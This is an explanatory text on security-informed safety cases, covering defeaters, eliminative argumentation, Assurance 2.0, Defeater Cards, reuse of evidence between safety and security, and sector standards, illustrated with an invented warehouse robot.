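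For complicated designs, a company can use a structured meeting such as the Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method, in which the people affected compare possible designs against a set of scenarios. Johnson and Kelly say this typically takes four days, though one case that Johnson cites took two days and didn't cover every scenario. Spending days on the analysis may be reasonable when choosing the design of a new pump, but it is far too slow for an urgent patch.

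Suppose the security team finds a serious vulnerability in a hospital's pumps and wants to install a patch today, but the safety team needs six weeks to test it. The person in charge needs to know from the security team how easily somebody could exploit the vulnerability, and from the safety team what the patch could break. The hospital could also disconnect the pumps from the network and have nurses set the doses at the bedside until the tests are finished, if there are enough nurses to do it safely. Whoever decides should record the reason and set a date to review the decision, so that a temporary arrangement doesn't become permanent because each team thinks the other is still working on the problem.

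## How can an attack defeat a safety argument?

The discovery of a vulnerability can undermine a safety case even if the system it describes hasn't changed. For example, a manufacturer may have written the safety case for a hospital pump without knowing that someone could exploit a vulnerability in it. Once the vulnerability is known, some claims in the case may turn out to be false, and others may be true but no longer supported. Engineers have to work out which part of the argument the attack affects before they can repair it.

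### A robot that stops for people

The following argument is invented and far shorter than a real safety case. Robots carry shelves around a warehouse where people also work. Each robot has a laser scanner to detect anyone in its path, and the manufacturer argues as follows:

- Claim: the robot stops before it touches a person.
- Evidence: a log of 3,000 trials in which somebody walked into the robot's path and the robot stopped every time.
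- Step from evidence to claim: a robot that stopped in all these trials will also stop in the warehouse.

As evidence about accidents, the log is fairly strong. A robot that failed to stop once in every 1,000 encounters, on average, would have only a 5% chance of getting through the trials without a failure:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

This calculation assumes that the log is accurate and that encounters in the warehouse resemble the trials. An attacker could make either assumption false.

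### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) classifies defeaters by the part of an argument they attack. Its example, adapted from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, is "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen".

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. If Harry has renounced his British citizenship, he isn't a citizen, wherever he was born.
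- An undermining defeater discredits the evidence. If Harry was really born in London, the argument has a false premise, although he may well be British.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the step from evidence to claim. If Harry's parents were both foreigners who hadn't legally settled in Bermuda, his birth there didn't make him British. He could still have acquired citizenship later.

Toulmin argued in 1958 that practical arguments, unlike logical proofs, are always open to exceptions. John Pollock, who studied this kind of reasoning, later distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters. Goodenough and colleagues credit Henry Prakken with drawing attention to undermining defeaters. They write the general form of such an argument as

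if E, then usually C, unless R, S, T, …

where E is the evidence, C is the claim, and the other letters are defeaters. The dots are there because nobody ever has a complete list.

The robot's argument is open to all three kinds of defeater.

| Kind | Security defeater | Response | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A security tester sends a forged "path clear" message over the wireless network, and the robot drives into a dummy | The robot accepts only messages with a valid authentication code | Somebody may steal the key or find a flaw in the software that checks the code |
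| Undermining | The log was on a shared server, where a contractor could have deleted failures | Independent observers repeat 300 of the trials | The sample may be too small to reveal a few deleted failures |
| Undercutting | Nobody tried to deceive the scanner in the trials, so they don't show what happens if somebody shines a laser at it | Engineers run trials with lasers and make the robot stop when readings are implausible | An attacker may produce readings that are false but plausible |

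Each defeater needs a different repair. The forged message exposes a fault in the robot, which the manufacturer has to fix. The insecure log may mean only that the manufacturer needs better evidence, since the robot might be safe. The untested scanner leaves a gap in the reasoning, and engineers won't know whether the robot also needs changing until they have tried to deceive the scanner. If they dazzle it and the robot hits a dummy, they have found a rebutting defeater by investigating an undercutting one.

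The responses also have limits. Repeating 300 trials would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure if the contractor had hidden a failure rate of one in 100, but only about a 26% chance if the rate were one in 1,000. If the robot stops whenever its readings are implausible, a prankster with a laser can halt the warehouse, much as an attacker could exploit the self-driving golf cart's emergency brake.

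### Eliminative argumentation

Goodenough and colleagues base their method on eliminative induction, an idea they trace to Francis Bacon. Confidence in a claim grows as analysts identify reasons to doubt it, called defeaters, and rule them out. If they have identified *n* defeaters and eliminated *i*, their confidence is *i*/*n*, which is called a Baconian probability. It can't be reduced like an ordinary fraction, because 2/4 means that two doubts remain and 1/2 means that only one does.

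Goodenough and colleagues' main example is a program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error that makes it fail every time it runs. A single test runs three of the blocks successfully, which raises the Baconian score for rebutting defeaters from 0/4 to 3/4. If each block had a one in 1,000 chance of containing such an error, the ordinary probability that the program has none would rise only from 0.996 to 0.999. Goodenough and colleagues prefer the Baconian score because it shows more clearly what the test achieved. They then add three doubts about the test results, such as whether the results are for the current version, and one about the reasoning. Of these four doubts, only the one about the reasoning has been answered, so the overall score is 4/8.

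The score depends on how the analyst divides the problem. The same program has two paths, and the test follows one of them, so an analyst who counted paths would get 1/2 instead of 3/4. For this reason, Goodenough and colleagues warn against comparing scores from different arguments. They also acknowledge that simply counting defeaters ignores differences in how likely or important they are.

These weaknesses are more serious when there is an attacker. A manufacturer that has dealt with 99 of 100 possible attacks has a score of 99/100, but an intruder needs only the remaining one. The score also falls when a tester finds a new attack, even though the robot is no more dangerous than before. A manufacturer could raise its score by adding trivial doubts and answering them. The list of unanswered doubts is therefore more useful than the score.

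Goodenough and colleagues say that engineers who can't eliminate a defeater must either fix the system or change the claim. For example, if a system sometimes fails in the cold, its manufacturer could claim only that it works above freezing and tell customers not to use it below that. Narrowing a claim works less well for security, because an intruder won't obey an instruction not to dazzle the scanner. The manufacturer can sensibly limit its claim only to conditions that somebody controls, such as use in a warehouse that admits only its own staff.

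### Revising an existing safety case

The robot's argument has only one claim, but a full safety case may have hundreds, and an attack could affect any of them. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, proposed a way to work through an existing case. Their paper's subtitle is "If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe", the slogan that PAS 11281 later repeated. The method has four steps:

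1. Write out the safety case as claims, arguments and evidence.
2. Review how security might affect each claim.
3. Look for security controls that could help to support the affected claims.
4. Review what those controls would do to the system's design, then repeat the process.

They demonstrated it on the outline of a safety case for a device such as a smart sensor or an infusion pump. The table gives their main revisions.

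| Original claim | What an adversary could change | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The device delivers its service | Somebody could use the device to attack others, or steal information that helps with a later attack | Describe the possible attackers, and add claims about confidentiality and about not helping attacks |
| It will continue to do so | Attackers become more capable, and existing defences weaken | Cover malicious events as well as benign ones, and reconsider how long the equipment can stay in use |
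| Its configuration is correct | Somebody could alter the settings | Keep the claim, but support it with independent checks and restricted access |
| The delivered device is equivalent to the one evaluated | Somebody could tamper with it in the supply chain | Keep the claim, but examine it more closely |
| Developers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards | A development tool could insert malicious code or deliberately fail to report a problem | Extend the claim beyond the product to its whole life cycle and the organisations involved |

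The hazards stayed the same, but the judgement of how likely they were to lead to an accident changed, because the original case had assumed that nobody was trying to cause one. Some revisions concern the evidence more than the device. For example, if somebody tampers with the warehouse robot's software before delivery, the results of the 3,000 trials may be genuine but apply to a different robot from the one the customer receives.

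For the third step, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud matched some of the claims to a US government catalogue of security controls. They matched the claim about configuration, for example, to controls that divide duties between people and give each user only the access they need. But a control doesn't support a claim until somebody has shown that it works, and the control may cause a new safety problem. They expected some compromises between security controls and the device's reliability and availability.

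They concluded that a significant portion of a safety case will have to address security explicitly, and that the design will sometimes need substantial changes. The example makes this plausible, since security affected claims at every level of the case. But the example was only an outline, they made the revisions themselves, and they didn't check whether the revised case would reveal more attacks than an ordinary security assessment. The risk assessment they also proposed had no separate step for resolving conflicts between safety and security, whereas PAS 11281 later included one.

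### How Assurance 2.0 records a doubt

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) made a systematic search for defeaters, or doubts about the case, part of building any assurance case. The aim is for confidence in the top claim to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would overturn it. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to record defeaters in a diagram of the case.

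Anyone with a concern adds a red oval that points to the relevant part of the argument. The concern can be vague at first, but someone eventually has to investigate it and attach a smaller argument that confirms or refutes it. Until then, the software marks the affected claim, and every claim that depends on it, as "unsupported". One unanswered question about the robot's log would therefore leave the top claim unsupported.

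An investigation can end in three ways:

- Engineers refute the defeater. For example, they find that the server kept a second copy of the log that the contractor couldn't alter. The defeater no longer affects the case, but they can keep it as a comment for anyone who later has the same doubt.
- Engineers confirm the defeater. They then have to revise the argument, and perhaps the robot, before marking the defeater as addressed.
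- Engineers accept the defeater as a residual risk, and explain why its likelihood and impact are tolerable.

The case is "closed" when it has no active defeaters or unsupported claims. Confirming a defeater usually makes a claim unsupported, not false. For example, a robot with a forged log may still be safe. The exception is an exact defeater, which states the opposite of the claim, such as "the robot does not stop before it touches a person". People who prefer eliminative argumentation can put an exact defeater near the top of the case and try to refute it. Bloomfield and colleagues cite reports of successful use on real systems, including the machine protection system of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In 2024 their own software couldn't yet handle this kind of refutation.

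They also recommend asking how well the evidence distinguishes between a true claim and a false one. One measure, from the statistician I. J. Good, is

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

For the robot, E is a log with no failures. A robot that always stops is certain to produce such a log, while one that fails once in 1,000 encounters has a 0.05 probability of doing so. The ratio is 1 / 0.05 = 20 in favour of the safe robot. If there is also a 0.2 probability that somebody would have deleted any failures, the unsafe robot's probability of a clean log rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24, and the ratio falls to about 4. The insecure server therefore makes the log much weaker evidence, even if nobody tampered with it.

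By the same measure, the original trials provide no evidence about whether a laser can dazzle the robot's scanner. A robot whose scanner can be dazzled would pass those trials just as often as one whose scanner can't, so the ratio of their pass rates is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Running a million more of the same trials would not change this.

In Assurance 2.0, engineers can also add up their remaining doubts to get a single figure. If they have a doubt of 0.02 about the message check, 0.01 about the log and 0.05 about the scanner, their confidence in the robot's top claim is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. Unlike the calculation for two redundant channels, this doesn't require the doubts to be independent, because adding them gives the worst case. But the inputs are still judgements, and Bloomfield and colleagues use the result to decide where more work is needed, not whether to accept a case.

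### When an answered doubt comes back

Suppose the manufacturer blocks forged "path clear" messages by making the robot check an authentication code. A year later, a researcher discloses a flaw in the checking software that lets forged messages through again. The defeater becomes active, and the top claim is unsupported until someone addresses it. If the manufacturer kept the old record, its engineers can see immediately which claims relied on the check. They might tell the warehouse to keep people away from the robots until a patch is ready.

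The manufacturer may also have to reconsider a risk it has accepted. For example, it may have accepted that somebody could dazzle the scanner because this seemed to require expensive laboratory equipment. If somebody then publishes a way to do it with a cheap laser pointer, that reason no longer holds, even though the scanner hasn't changed.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI, recommends that developers prepare for such discoveries with a quick way to investigate new defeaters after deployment, and that they deal with the most significant ones first. For the robot, a flaw that anyone on the wireless network could exploit would come before one that requires opening the casing.

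People disagree about whether reviewers of a finished case should see the defeaters. Bloomfield et al. quote their colleague Shankar: "an assurance argument is a brief, not a debate". But reviewers may want to know whether the developers considered the same doubts they have, so the software can show or hide the defeaters. Hiding them also helps security, because a list of accepted weaknesses would help an attacker.

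### Defeater Cards

A red oval has little room to explain who raised a doubt or what would reopen it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form for this information. They reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, then arranged the form under six questions. A card for the robot might look like this:

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
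| Metadata | Forged "path clear" messages; version 2; status: open |
| What? | Challenges the claim that the robot stops before it touches a person |
| Why? | The argument assumes that the robot rejects forged messages; a failure could injure someone |
| Who? | An outside specialist in wireless security |
| When? | Reopened after disclosure of a flaw in the checking software |
| Where? | All robots connected to the warehouse's wireless network |
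| How? | Keep people away until the patch is installed; afterwards, a stolen key would still be a risk |

The card is most useful to somebody who wasn't there when the doubt first came up. Gohar and colleagues recommend starting with projects where different teams develop and maintain the system and the safety case must keep changing.

Gohar and colleagues evaluated the cards with two case studies of their own, one on a drone's system for avoiding other aircraft and the other on a molecular program, in which DNA strands carry out a computation. They also published 12 more cards covering seven systems. These examples show that the cards can express very different doubts, but neither case study involves an attack. They report that users wrote cards that reviewers could understand, but leave formal user studies to future work. Nobody has yet shown that the cards help a team find more defeaters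 or respond to them faster.

A reviewer who checks only that every field on a card is filled in can miss a mitigation that doesn't fit the problem. The drone's card describes sensors that disagree when there is radar clutter or an object is partly hidden. The proposed mitigation is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which does nothing about radar clutter. The card does, however, leave the defeater open and record a remaining risk of missing other aircraft.

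Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company leaves out or misclassifies serious defeaters to make its case look stronger. They suggest outside assessments and automated searches of logs and failure histories as remedies. A standard form makes omissions within a card easier to notice, but it can't show that a whole card is missing.

### Asking a language model for doubts

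Thinking of defeaters takes time and imagination, so researchers have tried using language models to help. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) applied the idea to eliminative argumentation. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) tested it in two case studies and noted that an earlier proposal by Viger and colleagues lacked an empirical evaluation. Viger (2025) has since described practical experience of generating defeaters with language models in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*.

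These are early studies. *CoDefeater* investigated whether the approach was feasible and aimed to help safety analysts, who would still have to judge each suggestion. Even if a model produced many good defeaters, the case could still have others. GPT-4 Turbo is also long out of date, so its performance is a poor guide to what current models can do.

Gohar and colleagues complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". A model could easily produce hundreds of these for the robot, such as "unless the scanner fails" or "unless the network is insecure". A useful suggestion would name the message an attacker could forge and the claim it would affect, so an engineer could test it.

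### When can the search stop?

An old objection to defeaters is that somebody can always raise another doubt, and a model that never runs out of suggestions makes it more pressing. Goodenough and colleagues accept this, and point out that hazard analysis never finds every hazard either. They advise identifying as many defeaters as is "reasonable and practicable". This is fair, but a manufacturer and its regulator can still disagree about what is reasonable.

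Some branches of an argument end naturally. Eliminative argumentation marks a step "Is OK" when its premise is logically equivalent to its conclusion. For example, "the robot stopped in every trial" is equivalent to "there was no trial in which the robot failed to stop", so no attack could make one true and the other false. But the marker doesn't apply to doubts about whether the log is genuine or whether the trials resemble the warehouse, which is where the robot's security problems lie.

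Assurance 2.0 requires engineers to refute every defeater, or doubt about the argument, or accept it as a residual risk. They still need to decide when to stop looking for more. The test of indefeasibility helps, because it lets them stop when no credible new information would change their conclusion. But what is credible depends on who the attacker is. Engineers might reasonably dismiss a coincidence of three rare failures if they are considering only accidents, but an attacker may be able to cause all three together.

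An explicit description of the attacker, like the one Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud added to their example, can therefore limit which attacks the analysis has to consider. The manufacturer might include anybody who can reach the wireless network, but not somebody who can open the robot's casing. Analysts could still overlook an attack within this limit, but a reviewer can check whether they covered the attacker they described. The warehouse also learns that it is responsible for keeping strangers away from the robots.

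Two teams could also search separately and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many defeaters remain, as in the calculation for the bow-tie experiment. If each team found ten defeaters and only two were on both lists, the estimated total would be 50, a good reason to keep searching. A large overlap would be a weaker reason to stop, because both teams might have missed the same unfamiliar attack.

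In practice, time and money often determine when the search for defeaters stops. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) describes a series of workshops to help identify defeaters, which have limited time. A manufacturer that stops for this reason can reduce the danger by deciding in advance what will restart the search. For the robot, this could include a newly disclosed software flaw, a change to the warehouse network or an unexplained failure to stop. Someone also needs to be responsible for watching for these events and have the authority to take the robots out of service when one occurs.

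## Which evidence can serve both safety and security?

Finding defeaters and producing the evidence to answer them takes time and money, so a manufacturer that has already paid for 3,000 trials of its warehouse robot would like to cite them in the security case too. The two disciplines collect similar documents. For *Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations*, Mohamad, Steghöfer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 practitioners at six European companies in the automotive and medical sectors. All six companies treated reports from activities such as penetration tests and code reviews as security evidence. The paper cites an earlier survey of safety evidence, which found that companies relied most on test and review results, requirements and design specifications.

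The interviews also suggest that companies miss chances to share evidence. They often failed to recognise relevant documents as security evidence, so a useful safety test might never reach the security team. Companies can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a document is equally strong evidence in a safety case and a security case.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Requirements tracing links each requirement to the design, code and tests that fulfil it. A safety engineer can trace "the robot stops for people" to the trials, and a security engineer can trace "the robot rejects unsigned messages" in the same way. Tracing is better at revealing requirements that nobody implemented than functions that nobody required. BSI's *Technical Guide* (2025), a set of cards about common assumptions in safety and security, includes one on the belief that all functions come from a documented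 requirement. If the robot's programmers left in an old maintenance command, it might never cause an accident because no employee would send it, but an intruder might send it.

Code analysis tools look for errors in software, often without running it. One such error is a buffer overflow, where the software writes more data to a section of memory than fits there. This can crash the robot by accident or let an intruder run their own instructions, so the finding matters to both the safety and security teams. But a tool set up to find crashes may overlook a password written into the code.

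Formal proof transfers from safety to security better than most tests because it covers every input that the mathematical model allows, including those an attacker would choose. Engineers might prove that the robot's motor stops whenever the scanner reports a person nearby. The proof holds no matter who sends the robot its other messages. It doesn't help if an attacker makes the scanner report an empty path or replaces the program the engineers analysed.

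In fault injection, testers deliberately cause failures, for instance by cutting a cable or changing a bit in memory. This can expose weaknesses in both safety and security mechanisms. A test with a stuck bit might have revealed the fault in the weapon codes that Rushby described. But testers usually can't try every combination of faults. With 20 possible faults there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and an attacker may choose one that the testers left out. BSI also warns that test points could themselves introduce vulnerabilities.

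Penetration testing can support a safety case if the testers try to cause physical harm. Testers who take over a robot's server and stop there have found a serious security weakness, but they haven't shown whether an intruder could make the robot hit someone. *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering* (Paul, 2016) summarises an argument from 2004 that thinking like an adversary can also reveal safety problems unrelated to attacks.

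A field record of ten thousand hours in service without a collision is good evidence about ordinary accidents if the work stays the same, but weak evidence about attacks. Johnson and Kelly point out that the absence of an attack often reflects a lack of motive rather than a lack of means. That could change at any time, for example if a competitor or a sacked employee found a reason to attack.

A development-process audit checks whether people followed the required procedures. Code review records can serve both the safety case and the security case, but only if the reviewers looked for both kinds of problem. Another BSI card covers the assumption that a safety sign-off always includes an adequate security sign-off.

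| Evidence | What it supports for safety | What it supports for security | What must hold for reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements tracing | Engineers implemented and tested each safety requirement | They did the same for each security requirement | Both lists are complete, and somebody has looked for functions that no requirement covers |
| Code analysis | The software lacks certain errors that cause failures | It lacks certain errors that intruders exploit | The tool looks for both, and the installed code matches the analysed code |
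| Formal proof | A safety property holds for every input in the model | The property holds for hostile inputs too | The model includes everything the attacker can do |
| Fault injection | The system responds safely to the tested faults | It responds safely if an attacker causes those faults | The attacker can't cause worse combinations or choose worse moments |
| Statistical testing | Failures are rare in normal use | Security controls rarely obstruct normal use | The tests resemble actual use, and nobody selects inputs to cause failure |
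| Penetration testing | The attacks tried don't lead to injury | The attacks tried don't succeed | The testers are as capable as the expected attackers and pursue physical harm |
| Field records | Failures have been rare in service | Controls have stopped the attacks on record | Future conditions and attackers resemble past ones, and the records are genuine |
| Process audit | Developers followed the safety procedures | They followed the security procedures | The procedures and the audit cover both |

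### What 3,000 successful trials can show

Statistical testing gives the most precise result in the table, and the one that is easiest to misuse. In engineering terms, each time somebody walks into the robot's path is a demand on its stopping function. A robot that failed once in 1,000 demands would, as before, have only about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. If the testers chose the demands at random from normal use, this gives a 95% upper bound on *p*, the robot's probability of failing on any one demand. The bound is the value of *p* at which (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05:

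p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.000998

The manufacturer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the robot fails less than about once in 1,000 demands. The upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of failure-free trials, so a bound of one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 such trials.

The calculation depends on how the testers chose the demands. Suppose the scanner can't detect a person carrying a panel with a particular reflective pattern, which happens by chance in one of every ten million encounters. The 3,000 trials had about a 0.0003 probability of including such an encounter. If the robot has no other fault, its failure probability in normal use is one in ten million, so the bound is correct and even pessimistic. But a saboteur who knows the pattern can make the robot fail every time.

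The effect on the overall risk depends on how many demands the saboteur controls. If that fraction is *q*, and the attack succeeds with probability *a*, then

P(failure) = (1 − q) × p + q × a

With *p* at its upper bound of 0.001, an attack that always works and one hostile demand in every 100, the result is

0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

This is 11 times the bound from the trials, which contain no information about *q* or *a*. More trials of the same kind would reduce only *p*.

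The manufacturer can't fix this by hiring penetration testers and using the formula again after 3,000 of their attacks fail. Those attacks aren't a random sample of future attacks, and the testers learn from one attempt to the next. BSI similarly says that component failure statistics don't generally describe how digital technology fails, especially when an adversary is involved. Paul reports a more hopeful review from 2004, which concluded that probabilistic methods from dependability engineering could be extended to security. But it found significant obstacles, largely because faults are accidental and cyberattacks are intentional.

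Statistical testing is still useful in security. If the robot accepts 3,000 genuine stop commands chosen at random from normal use, the same calculation shows that its authentication check wrongly rejects fewer than about one in 1,000. The safety team needs that figure before it agrees to the check.

### When evidence goes out of date

Evidence that supports both cases may support one for longer than the other. The table shows how four events affect the evidence from the robot's trials and its penetration test.

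| Event | Trials of the stopping function | Penetration test |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher discloses a flaw in the message check | Still valid for accidents | No longer shows that forged messages fail |
| The manufacturer installs a patch | Apply to the old software | Needs repeating on the new software |
| The warehouse lays a smoother floor | No longer show that the robot can stop in time | Still valid |
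| A year passes without any changes | Still valid | Weaker, because attackers may have better methods |

The patch causes the most awkward conflict because it may restore security, but if it also slows the robot's computer, the robot might take longer to stop. Repeating 300 of the trials without a failure would give an upper bound of only about one in 100 on the probability of failure. The manufacturer can add the original 3,000 trials to these only if it has good reason to believe that the patch left the stopping function unchanged. This is easier to show if that function runs on a separate processor that the patch doesn't alter, so an early design decision can determine how much evidence remains valid after each update.

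Mohamad and colleagues observe that recent security standards require continuous risk assessment, which can produce new evidence throughout a product's life. They conclude that companies have to manage security evidence more dynamically than safety evidence. This means recording the software version, operating conditions and known attacks for which each result is valid. A single expiry date is not enough, because a newly disclosed vulnerability can make a security result obsolete the day after the test.

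### Counting the same evidence twice

When safety and security cases share evidence, a mistake in that evidence can undermine both. The robot's safety case might cite a test report to show that corrupted messages can't start the motor, while the security case cites the same report to show that forged messages can't. If the testers accidentally disconnected the motor, the report supports neither claim.

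When a safety case and a security case rely on the same report, their agreement confirms less than a manager may think, because one error in the report could make both wrong. If every report had a 0.05 probability of containing a serious error, and the cases relied on separate reports with unrelated errors, the probability that both were wrong would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. If they rely on one report, the probability is 0.05, which is 20 times as high. The two channels with a shared flaw have the same problem, except that here the flaw is in the argument.

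The safety and security cases can also rely on each other in a circular way. The safety team may assume that the security controls work, while the security team assumes that the robot will stop safely if those controls fail. BSI has a card for this problem too, which describes each side assuming that the other is perfect.

A company need not pay for separate safety and security evidence every time. When both cases share a report, two groups of specialists can check it for errors, and one correction can reach both cases. But somebody has to know which claims depend on the report. All six companies that Mohamad and colleagues interviewed considered tracing important, though they did it in different ways. Mohamad adds in his thesis that companies mainly handle security evidence within individual teams, and that their difficulties are more organisational than technical. A shared register could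 list every claim in either case that cites a given report. Where the argument against a dangerous failure relies on only one report, the company could then pay for a different kind of test, preferably done by different people.

### Three attempts at shared assurance

Researchers have been trying to share evidence between the two disciplines for more than 20 years. In 2002, a group led by Taylor compared DO-178B, a safety standard for aircraft software, with the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of computer products. According to Paul's summary, the two documents overlapped a great deal. For many of the aviation requirements, developers could satisfy both by adding security considerations or working more rigorously.

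DO-178B had no counterpart to three classes of security requirement: guidance documents, delivery and operation, and vulnerability assessment. These gaps matter because a product can pass every safety test and still reach the customer with altered software. Vulnerability assessment is also where someone deliberately looks for ways to break in. The group's merged process therefore added all three.

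The comparison assumed that developers would meet every DO-178B requirement, so it shows what an aircraft software company must add for security, but not what a security company must add for safety. It made dual certification look feasible, but because it compared only documents, it couldn't show how much money a real project would save or whether two certifiers would accept the same report. Both documents have since changed.

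SafSec was a British attempt, supported by the Ministry of Defence, to develop a common method for safety assurance and security accreditation, the official approval to operate a system that handles sensitive information. Lautieri, Cooper and Jackson (2005), in *SafSec*, presented it as a way to use what the two have in common. Cockram and Lautieri (2007), in *Combining Security and Safety Principles in Practice*, then applied it in a detailed example, using aspects of security to support the safety argument and safety techniques to support the accreditation.

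Their argument used "dependability by contract", in which the contract for each part of a system states what that part guarantees and what it requires from the others. The robot's message checker could guarantee that it passes on only authenticated commands, provided that the key store keeps its keys secret. Both teams can cite this guarantee and see the condition attached to it. The example showed that an argument can be built this way. It is much weaker evidence that the method saves effort. Showing that would require comparing it with a project that built its safety and security cases separately.

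The European project AMASS was far larger. It ran from 2016 to 2019 with a budget of €20.5 million, according to *AMASS*, a project page from UC3M, a participating university. The partners built an open-source software platform for managing assurance cases, evidence and compliance with standards. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, one of the project's goals was to show that reusing assurance results could reduce the cost of certification.

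de la Vara, Ruiz and Blondelle (2020), in *Assurance and Certification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, report on 11 industrial case studies. In one, Schneider Electric worked on devices that carry out commands from a control centre in electrical substations. The team modelled a safety standard and a security standard in the platform, selected the parts that applied, and reused evidence such as the product design and a validation report between assurance projects. Another case study produced a combined safety and security case for a component that tells an automated car where it is.

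The practitioners reported 31 different benefits, but only two concerned reuse, and each came from a single case study. De la Vara and colleagues found this surprising and suggest that the platform's support may have been too basic, or too far ahead of what companies currently do. Some of the reuse in the project also had little to do with sharing between safety and security. Infineon reused safety documents within a family of products, and Honeywell looked at reusing documents from automotive technology in aircraft.

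Only one of the 11 case studies used the platform's impact analysis, which matters for expiry because it helps engineers find what a change affects. The case studies show that practitioners could manage both kinds of evidence in one tool, but not how much the tool saved. The practitioners listed benefits and possible improvements in their own words, there was no control group, and de la Vara and colleagues say that the lack of precise data makes cost reductions hard to demonstrate directly.

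The wider literature doesn't fill this gap. *Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2020) reviewed 51 papers and found that methods for building security cases still lacked validation and practical advice on keeping the cases up to date.

### Who may read the case?

Sharing evidence gives more people the chance to misuse it. Reviewers need to see a safety argument's weak points to judge it, and Johnson and Kelly warn that these could also guide an attacker. Paul describes a 2003 master's thesis that called confidentiality irrelevant to safety, but the thesis covered only direct harm. Although stealing a safety case injures nobody directly, the thief may learn from it which sensor to deceive.

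A company can't always control who sees the evidence, either. At one company in Mohamad and colleagues' study, the legal team would collect evidence about a product's security if somebody sued. The company would present it in court, where the opposing side could use it too.

One response is an access-restricted argument, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. For the warehouse robot, the versions might look like this:

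- Anyone can read the main claims, the kinds of attacker the manufacturer considered and the conditions for safe use.
- The warehouse also learns what it has to do, such as keeping strangers off the wireless network, and what to do if a control fails.
- The regulator and independent reviewers can read everything, including the full test reports and the weaknesses that remain.

The shorter versions should still show where a claim depends on restricted evidence, who checked it and when, and whether it is still valid. If a new attack defeats the message check, the manufacturer can mark the claim as unsupported without publishing the attack. Its safety team may not need the technical details, but it needs to know that a forged message can start the motor.

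Restricting access to evidence leaves fewer people to find mistakes in it and makes it easy for a company to hide poor evidence by calling it sensitive. An independent reviewer with full access should therefore approve what the company withholds, and the company should have to explain how each omitted detail would help an attacker. The company could probably justify withholding the location of an unpatched robot, but probably not the number of trials in which the robot failed to stop.

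Documents also leak, so the engineers should ask whether the robot would still be acceptably safe if an attacker had read the whole case. They can replace a stolen key within hours, but if safety depends on nobody knowing that a reflective panel blinds the scanner, a leak may force them to replace the scanner in every robot.

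## What do standards and regulators require where the two meet?

Standards and regulators in several industries, including those that make cars, aircraft and insulin pumps, now require some contact between a company's safety and security teams. It helps to compare these requirements by who must tell whom what, when they must do it, and what proof they must produce. Most of the rules specify only some of these.

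A standard is usually voluntary until a law, a regulator or a contract makes it compulsory. The dates below identify the editions discussed here. Standards bodies revise their documents at different times, so a company has to check which edition its regulator or customer expects.

### Five sectors compared

| Sector | Who tells whom what | When | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial control | Whoever assesses the safety system's vulnerabilities gives the results to its designers | During the plant's risk assessment | A written description of threats, consequences and countermeasures |
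| Cars | Safety and cybersecurity staff exchange relevant information | No fixed moment | A safety case and a cybersecurity case |
| Aircraft | Safety engineers tell security engineers which failures matter and how severe they are | Alongside development | A security plan and results for the certification authority |
| Medical devices | Each team tells the other about risks or controls that affect its work | At three points in the risk process | A security risk report in the application to sell the device |
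| Nuclear power (US) | The operator tells "appropriate" staff about conflicts | Before a change | No set form, but audits cover the activity |

In industrial control, the more specific standards have stricter security requirements. IEC 61508 (2010), the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires engineers to consider malevolent action in their hazard analysis and recommends a security threat analysis if an attack is reasonably foreseeable. IEC 61511 (2016), which covers process plants, requires a security risk assessment of the safety instrumented system. At the Saudi plant where the Triton malware appeared, such an assessment should have covered how somebody could reach the safety system's workstation.

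The IEC 62443 series covers the security of industrial control systems. Its part on risk assessment, IEC 62443-3-2 (2020), requires designers either to put safety equipment in a separate network zone or to treat the whole zone containing it as safety-related. This requirement is specific, but the security team can apply it only if the safety team has told it which devices count as safety equipment.

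IEC TR 63069 (2019) gives guidance on how safety and security should relate, but as a technical report it can't impose requirements. It recommends that security measures protect safety functions, that safety measures not weaken security, and that the two sets of measures be compatible. It also lets safety engineers assume that the security measures work when they evaluate safety functions. This keeps the safety analysis manageable, but someone has to tell the safety engineers when the assumption stops being true.

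ISO 26262 (2018), the main automotive standard for functional safety, requires a company to maintain effective communication channels between functional safety and cybersecurity, and ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), the main cybersecurity standard, requires channels between them too. A monthly meeting might satisfy both requirements, even if it never covered specific hazards such as brake failure. ISO/SAE 21434 also requires security analysts to rate the injuries an attack could cause using the severity scale in ISO 26262. This less prominent requirement probably does more to connect the two teams' work, because both describe a brake failure in the same terms.

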